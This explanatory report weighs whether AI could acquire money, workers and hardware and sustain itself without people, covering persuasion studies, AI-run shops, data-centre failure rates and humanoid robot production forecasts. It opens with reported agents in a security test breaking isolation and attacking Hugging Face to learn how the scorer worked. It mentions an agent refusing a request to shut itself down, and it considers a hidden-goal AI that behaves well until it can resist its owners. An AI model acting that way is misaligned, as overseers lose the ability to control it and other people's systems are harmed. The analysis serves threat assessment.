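In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers to gain unauthorised access, but little evidence that they could keep control of money or computers for long while people tried to take them back.

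### Persuading and paying people

An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, and it could use them to recruit people for physical jobs that it can't do. Its helpers wouldn't have to share its aims or even know them, just as a delivery driver doesn't have to know why someone ordered a parcel. But the AI has to reach these people first, and they can quit, go to the police or demand payment through a bank.

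The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a control chatbot that didn't try to persuade them. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and they earned £140 an hour, plus prizes for the best performers. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

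Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

So AI can already beat professionals at getting small sums out of strangers by text. It's less clear how much money an AI could raise this way. Conversations took about ten minutes, so an AI holding them one at a time would have brought in about an extra £1.28 an hour, which is less than the hourly rent on one H100. A server can hold many conversations at once, which would bring in much more for the same rent. But nobody could give more than £1, and the money was a bonus from the researchers, so the experiment can't show whether the AI could have got £100 out of someone's savings. People might also be more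 suspicious of an organisation they had never heard of than of a famous charity.

In their other experiments, on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI beat champion debaters. When they limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from producing far more claims than a person could, which would probably help less in a spoken conversation.

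The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. An AI that needed people's support for years would probably have to keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messaging platforms have their own identity checks, so even a very persuasive AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to influence.

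Paying people may be more reliable than persuading them, and AI agents can already recruit. When the Stockholm café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Luna also hired staff in San Francisco, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Kaia Rivera, one of the staff, said she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgets things. When another worker asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app, but had no Venmo account.

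These trials show that people will take orders from an AI when a company they can hold responsible backs it, but not whether they would keep working for an AI that the authorities were trying to shut down. Some probably would for enough money, since criminal organisations can hire people too.

### Receiving resources from companies and governments

Andon Labs leased the shop and then put Luna in charge of it, so Luna didn't have to pass a credit check or find a landlord. A company that deploys an AI removes most of the barriers that would stop an escaped one in the same way. The company has already proved its identity to the bank, and it pays the data centre to keep the AI running. Security staff have no break-in to detect, because the AI is doing what the company set it up to do.

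This could happen on a large scale because there is usually a good reason to give an AI a little more authority. A company whose AI can spend money without waiting for approval can act faster than a rival that has a person check every purchase, and a government may worry that a hostile country's armed forces will automate first. An AI could end up in charge of a large share of the economy without anyone deciding that it should.

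Some early signs of this come from a UK AI Security Institute study of more than 1,000 publicly listed software tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. The institute worked from the tools' public listings, so it couldn't tell how many people used them or how much money they moved.

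Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, said at a *Fortune* conference in June 2026 that AI could already run a vending machine business, and might be about two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care, as Lichtenberg reports. His company exists to test AI at running businesses, and its own results give reasons to expect slower progress. When about 25 journalists gave one of its agents, Vendo, dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. After Luna's first months, Petersson told the *New York Times* that the experiment proved businesses shouldn't give AI full control, as Entrepreneur reports.

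Delegation could also stall because owners disagree. If thousands of companies deploy AI from rival developers, each system will control a small part of the resources delegated to AI, and many of the systems will compete for the same customers. But if most companies choose the same model, copies of that one AI could together control a great deal. They would be much more powerful working together than each serving its own employer.

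How much control an AI gains this way depends on how easily the owner can take the resources back. Andon Labs could cancel Luna's credit card in a few minutes. A company that had dismissed its accountants, and whose AI was the only one that understood the books, would find it much harder to take back control of its money. An obedient AI wouldn't resist, but the owner would be the one acquiring the resources and might never want to take them back. An AI that secretly had other aims would have a reason to behave just as well until it had enough resources to resist, so the owner couldn't tell the two apart even after years of good service.

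None of these business trials tested whether an AI would give up its resources when its owner wanted them back. In the closest case, one of the journalists asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. That was probably the right response to a customer, since a business couldn't survive if it closed whenever a customer asked. In a more useful test, Andon Labs would tell one of its agents, halfway through a profitable month, that the lab was closing the business and wanted the money back.

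## What does AI depend on today, and how long would it last without people?

An AI that kept its money and rented servers would still need people to keep those servers running. How urgently it needed them would depend on what it was trying to do. Chips already in a data centre can keep computing as long as they have power, cooling and a network connection. Making more chips takes factories, which need mines, refineries and ships.

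The table shows what would fail first if all human work stopped tomorrow and AI had only the machines already in place. The times are rough estimates because nobody has tested this scenario.

| Layer | What people still do | What machines already do | When trouble would probably start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and fuel | Supply fuel, repair lines and plants, handle emergencies | Balance supply and demand from second to second | Hours to weeks |
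| Cooling | Maintain pumps, chillers and water supplies | Control temperature and flow | Minutes after a power cut, otherwise weeks to months |
| Networks | Replace switches, mend cut cables | Send traffic by another route | Weeks to months |
| Servers | Replace broken parts | Find faults and move work to spare servers | Gradual loss over months to years |
| Chip factories | Repair and adjust machines | Carry wafers and run most processing steps | Days for new chips, years for AI that already has chips |
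| Mining, refining, transport | Operate and repair equipment, load and unload | Drive some trucks and trains, run much of a refinery | Days to months for the factories that use the materials |

### Power would probably fail first

The supply of electricity on a grid has to match demand at every moment. Automatic controls do most of the balancing, but people step in when several things go wrong at once. In February 2021, Texas grid operators cut off power to millions of customers to prevent a collapse that they later said had been minutes away. AI could probably do much of the work in a control room, which is mostly reading data and giving instructions, but it couldn't lift a fallen tree off a power line.

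Fuel would be a problem even if the power lines stayed up. Gas power stations mostly burn gas as the pipeline delivers it, so they would stop soon after the wells or compressors did. A coal station may have several weeks of coal on site. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuellings, but it would probably shut itself down much sooner if nobody dealt with its faults. Data centres have backup generators, typically with enough diesel for a day or two.

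Solar panels and hydroelectric dams need no fuel deliveries, so a data centre with its own panels and batteries could outlast the grid by months or even years. Such a data centre is the main exception to the estimate of hours to weeks.

Large AI systems also make the grid harder to run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3, reports that when tens of thousands of chips start or pause together, a data centre's power use can change instantly by tens of megawatts.

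Cooling depends on electricity too, and often on water. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), cooling takes millions of gallons a day, and two-thirds of the US data centres built since 2022 are in places where water is scarce. Most of the water that AI uses goes to the power plants that supply the data centres, so a water shortage at those plants could stop an AI even if its own data centre had enough water.

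Outages at a real system also suggest that chips aren't the weakest part. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a research system in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI). It had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by a GPU error. Three came from network problems, two from file systems, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

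### Software can work around a broken server but can't repair it

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, the training had 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system with roughly 2,000 AI chips. Its software handled 43% of hardware failures without human help in March 2025 and 98% in July.

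Data centres still need people to repair broken servers. "Handled" here means only that the software finds the faulty server, takes it out of use and restarts the work on a healthy one. In the SIGMA system, repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

Spare servers run out quickly if nobody replaces them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* describes a cluster of a million GPUs in which 20 servers fail every hour, so 480 spares are enough if replacements take a day. Without replacements, those spares would last 24 hours, and then the cluster would start to shrink.

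Losing chips would disrupt training an AI more than running one that is already trained. In ordinary training, all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop thousands of them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that failures and restarts would leave only 44% of the time for useful training with that many GPUs. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that could keep training when another group failed. Copies of a trained model depend on each other even less, so if half the servers broke, about half the copies could keep running.

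An AI could also fix some faults itself. Many GPU errors on Delta needed only a reset or a reboot, which software can usually trigger remotely. In one case, a memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone that the chip needed a reset. An AI that monitored its own hardware might catch such an error sooner.

Network parts seem to fail less often than GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month and 0.051% of those switches had a critical error or crashed. Both rates are below 1% a year. A failed switch can cut off many servers, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches. Long-distance cables are more exposed, and when a digger or an anchor cuts one, somebody has to go there and repair it.

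### How long would the chips last?

The most widely used failure rate comes from the same Llama 3 training run. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. That is 220 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. TrendForce reports the same figure and gives 27% over three years, which is 9% multiplied by three. If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, the loss after three years is about 25%.

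If a fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the time until half are gone is

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-f)}$$

With *f* = 0.09, this is 7.3 years. The result depends a lot on which faults count as a lost chip.

| Yearly loss | What counts as a lost chip | Half gone after | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | GPU and memory faults in Meta's newer training job | 23 years | 74% |
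| 6% | Faulty GPUs only, in the Llama 3 run | 11 years | 54% |
| 9% | Faulty GPUs and memory, in the Llama 3 run | 7 years | 39% |
| 17% | Every unexpected interruption in the Llama 3 run | Under 4 years | 16% |

The 17% row is surely too pessimistic, because it counts software bugs as dead chips. Even the 9% row probably overstates the loss, because an interruption doesn't always leave a chip permanently unusable.

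The 3% comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 10% per GPU a year from all causes, and GPU and memory faults made up 30% of those interruptions. But the same paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which implies nearly three times as many failures per GPU. The figure for GPU and memory faults could therefore be close to 9% after all.

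Counting single chips may also make the decay look too slow. If 9% of chips fail in a year and the failures are independent, only 47% of eight-chip servers will still have all eight working. An AI that could use only complete servers would lose half its computing power in about eleven months, while one that could use the remaining chips in damaged servers would lose little. Other server parts also break. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If every failure were permanent and disabled a server, half the servers would be lost in one to three years.

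People also disagree about how long GPUs last in service. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an unnamed Google architect who expected them to last one to two years under heavy use, and three at most. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that estimate to a social media post that apparently quoted a paid interview, in which the architect had a reason to sound confident. He points out that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

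Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence. According to Goedecke, more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest of its stacked cages survived for three years, while a 9% yearly loss would have left 75%. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in that cage's coolest positions still worked, compared with a little over 60% in its warmest positions. An AI whose cooling pumps were failing should therefore expect its chips to fail faster too. Titan's GPUs also needed help to last this long. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework.

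Cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about six years in their accounts, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* forecasts that this will fall to five. These periods are a poor guide to how long the hardware physically lasts, because a company may scrap a working chip when a newer one does more work for the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have good reason to keep using the old ones.

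Even at IBM's highest failure rate, half the servers would last more than a year, while most power stations would probably stop within weeks. So chip wear would be the limiting factor only for an AI that already had its own electricity and cooling.

### Replacing the chips takes much of the world's industry

An AI could manage without new chips for years, but it couldn't grow for long, and Ajeya Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires growth. The factories that make the most advanced chips use lithography machines from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Automated carriers already move wafers between machines in these factories. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee says he would expect machines to do most of the routine work there already, with people present because the machines sometimes need fixing, but that he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong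 view.

The supply chain involves more industries further back. A chip factory needs very pure silicon, gases and chemicals, and a data centre needs copper, steel and transformers. According to the IMF, prices for many of the metals that AI depends on have spiked, and importing regions have responded with recycling programmes and alliances with countries in Africa and Latin America that have the ores.

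Lee mainly argues that the jobs machines can't do in these industries are spread out. If a mine in Chile runs itself 99% of the time, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Somebody also has to be on site to replace cables on telephone poles or connect them in crawl spaces. An AI would therefore need people, or robots as versatile as people, in thousands of places.

Building new data centres takes skilled workers too. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders, and heating and cooling technicians, and says industry leaders increasingly see labour, as much as chips and power, as a constraint on growth.

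### How many people does AI need today?

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees, but neither has a measured figure. Cotra says she doesn't know the number, and Lee can't say whether a society in which AI directed human workers would need millions of them or hundreds of millions. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from power production to TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips), and count how much people and robots each do.

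It would be hard to count the people AI depends on. Suppose a power station has 50 workers and sends a tenth of its electricity to a data centre. Dividing the workers in proportion gives five, but five people couldn't run the station. The 50 workers also need food, housing and doctors, and it isn't obvious where to stop counting. Economists could estimate how many jobs depend on spending on AI by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. But the smallest number of people who could keep some AI running might be far lower, if they shut down most data centres and looked after only a few.

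The number of people needed *per AI* could also fall without any progress in robotics. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a figure of about 7 million AI workers. If 20 million people sustained that many, there would be nearly three people for each AI worker. Better software might double the number of AI workers on the same chips without requiring more miners or electricians.

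*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) is the closest thing to a systematic study. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher in Tokyo, lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, in five groups covering hardware, resources, sensing, learning and cooperation. The hardware group includes self-repair, spare parts, the upkeep of chip factories and self-replication. He had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with full, remote or no human support.

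In four of the five trials, every technology was rated harder as human help decreased, and self-replication was among the hardest. Yamakawa concludes that AI would probably need more than a century to become independent without human help. But in a second trial with Gemini, the technologies were rated harder to achieve with more human support. Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much. His list is a useful starting point for Cotra's map, but it doesn't count workers or machines, and the ratings mostly reflect what chatbots trained on human writing judged plausible.

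### Could AI learn what chip workers know?

Even a complete count of workers would leave out what they know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. So much of the work relies on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. He thinks work throughout the economy relies on this kind of knowledge.

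Cotra's first reply is that companies will already have trained AI on these tasks, because automating them would be profitable. Lee doubts it would be so profitable, since a factory might save its workers' wages without making chips any faster. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outgrowing TSMC's production, so the real gain would come from opening more factories without having to find more experts.

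Her second reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it hadn't been taught. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The first reply is convincing for common tasks but weaker for rare ones, because a fault that happens every ten years may never appear in the AI's training data. The reply also works only if chip makers share some of their most valuable secrets with an AI developer or train the AI themselves. The second reply would cover rare faults, but physical experiments take time however intelligent the AI is. A wafer can spend around three months in an advanced factory, so an AI that had to see finished chips before trying again would get about four successive attempts a year. Running many tests in parallel and checking wafers partway through would help a lot, though probably less with a fault that shows up only in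 the finished chip.

Lee's thought experiment is strongest against an AI that suddenly loses its human workers before it has done their jobs. It is much weaker if AI has already been running the factories for years, which Cotra expects to happen first. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree partly about how much work companies will hand over to AI while human experts are still there to correct mistakes.

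A chip maker could test the two replies separately by letting an AI run a production line while engineers watched without giving advice. The company would introduce some faults that were in the AI's training data and some that weren't. If the AI fixed only the familiar faults, its training would have worked, but Cotra's second reply would look doubtful. If it fixed the unfamiliar ones about as fast as experienced engineers do, Lee's estimate of decades would look far too long. New factories in the United States could provide similar evidence, because Lee suspects that the main obstacle there is transferring what Taiwanese experts know. If AI helped those factories match the output and quality of Taiwan's with far fewer visiting experts, it would have learned some of what textbooks leave out.

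## When could AI and robots keep themselves running without people?

An AI that knew everything a chip engineer knows would still need machines to do the engineer's physical work, and that of miners, electricians and crane operators. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems and robots might manage all of this within five years, and she thinks they more likely than not will within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems and robots could probably keep going for centuries.

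Lee's median is 2076. In Cotra and Lee, he says it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. If that were the last step, the first such robot would arrive around 2056 to 2066 on his median timeline, so most of the wait he expects would come before mass production starts.

Cotra bases her forecast partly on robots, but she also thinks a superintelligence might invent microscopic machines that copy themselves. Evidence that robotics will progress slowly would therefore lengthen her timeline, but it wouldn't remove her whole case for a short one.

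### What would AI have to do?

Without people, AI wouldn't need new mines right away. Cotra points out that it could first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those gains would eventually run out, and robots would have to repair the power stations and buildings in the meantime. Over time, AI would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect its equipment from geomagnetic storms (disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids).

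Even if robots could do all the necessary work, they would have to be in place before people disappeared. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. The industry is less regulated than many consumer businesses, its companies are keen on new technology, and if a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the supply chain. This argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power grids. An AI company that bought a copper mine would still need permits and would have to wait for someone to build the robots.

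Cotra expects AI to quickly get the machines it needs. In 2025 she told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She said such AI could get people to build robots for it, and within a year or two it might control enough machines to make more of itself. If that AI arrived in 2032, her ten-year forecast would leave less than four years to build the robots.

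### Do robots lack good minds or good bodies?

Lee wrote before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he expects it would lack enough good robot bodies. Cotra thinks minds are the bigger bottleneck, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could turn existing robots into useful workers, whereas on Lee's view factories will first have to replace those robots with better ones.

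Some of the evidence favours Cotra. In 2025, Google DeepMind released videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence got robots to do high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. This suggests that good software can make up for crude hands, at least on some tasks.

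Wang Xingxing, chairman of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has also become more optimistic about AI for robots. He used to say a breakthrough might take up to ten years and now expects one within one to three, according to JPMorgan analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. Wang sells robots, so his optimism is weak evidence by itself. But Unitree has also raised its research budget, which in the third quarter of 2026 was about three and a half times what it had been a year earlier, partly because of spending on AI models.

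One way to test whether a robot is limited by its software or its hardware would be to have a skilled person control it remotely. If the person could do a job that the robot's own software couldn't, the software would be the problem. If the person also failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who control robots remotely usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

### Touch and dexterity

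The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots for homes, factories and warehouses, thinks touch is the main thing robots lack. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

Companies such as Tesla and Figure are trying to train humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands. They hope to repeat AI's success with speech, images and text, where programs learned from huge collections of examples. Brooks replies that in each of those cases, engineers already knew how to record the right information. The telephone industry, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and a video leaves out most of what a hand feels.

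A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

Hardware is a problem too. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He expects that it will take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

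One reply is that robots don't have to feel things the way people do. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions the suggestion that a robot could combine pressure sensors with infrared ones, just as self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for weak cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

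The match experiment also suggests that clumsiness may be less of an obstacle than it looks, since the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked 160 hours a week instead of 40 would do the same amount of work. This comparison is generous to robots, because the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and a dropped match costs less than a dropped silicon wafer.

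Brooks gives a good reason to doubt that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity from videos. It is a weaker reason to think AI couldn't run an industry, because an industry can change its machines to suit clumsy robots. But somebody would have to make those changes throughout the supply chain before people were gone.

### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee also worries that robot bodies wear out. A person can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

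Suppose each trip to the factory for repairs costs $2,000 and the robot works 100 hours between trips. Repairs alone would cost $20 per hour of work, and in many countries hiring a person would be cheaper. If the robot's elbow lasted 5,000 hours, repairs would cost 40 cents an hour.

An AI without people wouldn't need robots to be cheaper than human workers, so it could use much worse robots than a company would. If robots could repair each other, and every 100 hours of use required two hours of robot repair work, the fleet would spend only about 2% of its time on repairs. It would still need new motors.

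So frequent breakdowns wouldn't necessarily stop AI from sustaining itself, but they could stop companies from buying enough robots in the first place. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot similarly says that building a working prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it over the long term are entirely separate challenges (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

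### What delivery robots and self-driving cars suggest

Lee is pessimistic largely because he has reported on robots that worked but weren't widely adopted. Starship's delivery robot is a box on wheels that moves at four miles an hour, and he doesn't think it needed any major hardware breakthrough. He suspects the company grew slowly because the robots needed repairs and human attention, and because delivering lunches doesn't earn much.

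With self-driving cars, the difficulty was mostly software. Lee says that ten years ago, Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when they would reach 99.99%. That meant cutting failures by a factor of 100, and the date turned out to be very hard to predict. Waymo's technology now basically works, but Lee still expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build factories and get permission from regulators.

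These cases are good evidence that a working machine can take a long time to spread, but they are less useful for judging how long a chip factory would take to automate. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, so a robot that helped to make more of them could earn far more than one that delivers lunches. A factory robot would also make its early mistakes away from the public, unlike a self-driving car, so people's reluctance to be test subjects, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss, matters less. Developers would still have to wait for failures to learn from.

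Production of other machines has grown quickly when buyers badly needed them. During the war in Ukraine, production of small drones flown by video link began in craft workshops and grew to more than two million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. US output of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before demand surged in the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. But the drones and planes already did their job before production took off, whereas humanoid robots can't yet do most jobs.

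### How long would it take to build enough robots?

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs become quite predictable once they have started, but said repairs would remain a problem.

If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, they would have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots by the end of year *n*. The total would reach 10 million after about 10 years and 100 million after about 13.

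More generally, let *P* be the first year's output, *N* the number of robots needed, and *g* the factor by which output grows each year. The number of years it takes is

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \frac{N(g-1)}{P}\right)}{\ln g}$$

With a first-year output of 10,000, this gives the following times.

| Output doubles every | Years to 1 million | Years to 10 million | Years to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
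| Two years | 10.8 | 17.4 | 24.0 |
| Year | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Six months | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

If AI needed only a tenth as many robots, output would have to double about 3.3 fewer times. That would shorten the wait by more than six years if output doubles every two years, but by less than two years if it doubles every six months.

Nobody knows how many robots AI would need. Cotra talks about millions and Lee about 100 million or a billion. If tens of millions of people sustain AI today, 20 million might be a reasonable estimate of that workforce. Five million robots could replace them if each worked at human speed for 160 hours a week, four times a 40-hour human week. At a quarter of human speed, it would take 20 million robots.

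The table counts every robot ever made, including those that have worn out. This matters less while production is growing quickly. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted three years, about seven-eighths of all the robots ever made would still be working.

### Where does production stand in 2026?

The starting figure of 10,000 a year is already out of date. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Market researchers' counts for that year range from about 13,000 by Omdia, reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), to about 18,000 by IDC, reported by CGTN (2026). Omdia credited one manufacturer, Unitree, with 4,200 humanoids, but Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500.

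Growth in 2026 has been faster than in the example. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, shipments will have roughly tripled in a year.

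If output doubles every year, starting at 50,000 robots instead of 10,000 saves 2.3 years. With 50,000 made in 2026, the total would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million around the end of 2036. If AI needed 100 million robots, that would be slightly too late for Cotra's forecast.

Market forecasts also imply rapid growth but differ on the pace. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 shipments by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year, close to the yearly doubling in the example. 聯合新聞網 reports that JPMorgan now expects Unitree to sell 111,000 humanoids in 2028, or 21% of the world market. That implies sales of about 530,000 robots worldwide, two years sooner than IDC expects.

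Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but they warn against extrapolating this trend. Doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from a few hundred thousand, and most buyers so far wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

They also asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027 and money were no obstacle. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current production, if it all went to humanoids, would be enough for only about 500,000 a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many of these gears, so fewer could be built at first.

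Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If factories made 2 million in 2031 and doubled output each year after that, they would have made 100 million more robots by the autumn of 2036. If they made 10 million in 2031 and doubled output at the same rate, they would reach that total in 2034.

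Factories could possibly make 100 million robots by Cotra's date, but probably only if robots become broadly capable within the next few years. If robots became broadly capable in the early 2030s instead, her forecast would depend on AI needing far fewer than 100 million. If output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories would have made about 6 million humanoids by the end of 2032. Robots helping to build robots would speed this up, but Denain and Rivière leave that effect out of their main estimates.

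### What are the robots used for?

Most of the humanoid robots sold in 2026 aren't doing anything that AI would need for self-sufficiency. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performance, research and producing training data. About 19% went to service work such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

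Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 4,000 robots in six months, or 8,000 a year. If only those robots count, the example's original starting figure of 10,000 a year is still slightly too high. Someone who accepts Cotra's extrapolation could therefore argue for starting it about two and a half years later than total shipments suggest.

Another count suggests that more of the robots do useful work. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments for the same six months, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. The two breakdowns may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows.

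Robot manufacturers report some progress in factories. AgiBot says it had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It has groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, which it sells mainly to car and electronics factories, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

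But most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. IT之家 reports that Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Some of the demand may not last. Chinese regulators have slowed stock market listings of humanoid robot makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. Even so, sales to theme parks could lower costs and help manufacturers learn which parts fail, so that they can build better factory robots later.

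### Why the last few per cent of the work matters

Even if robots become good at factory work, Lee expects AI to still need people for the scattered tasks that machines can't do. He thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to buy a simple robot that does 90% of a job, bolt it to the floor and have a person bring it the parts. They might eventually automate 95 to 99% of the work this way, but if they expanded by copying this arrangement, they would need more people as well as more robots.

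Collier asked Cotra about the many suppliers further back in the chain, which have less reason to automate than a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. She compares it with the history of AI software. Arithmetic and chess each had their own programs, but coding, conversation and essay writing all improved at about the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of text. Physical work might follow the same pattern. The comparison's weak point, which Brooks identifies, is that the text already existed, while most of the touch data doesn't.

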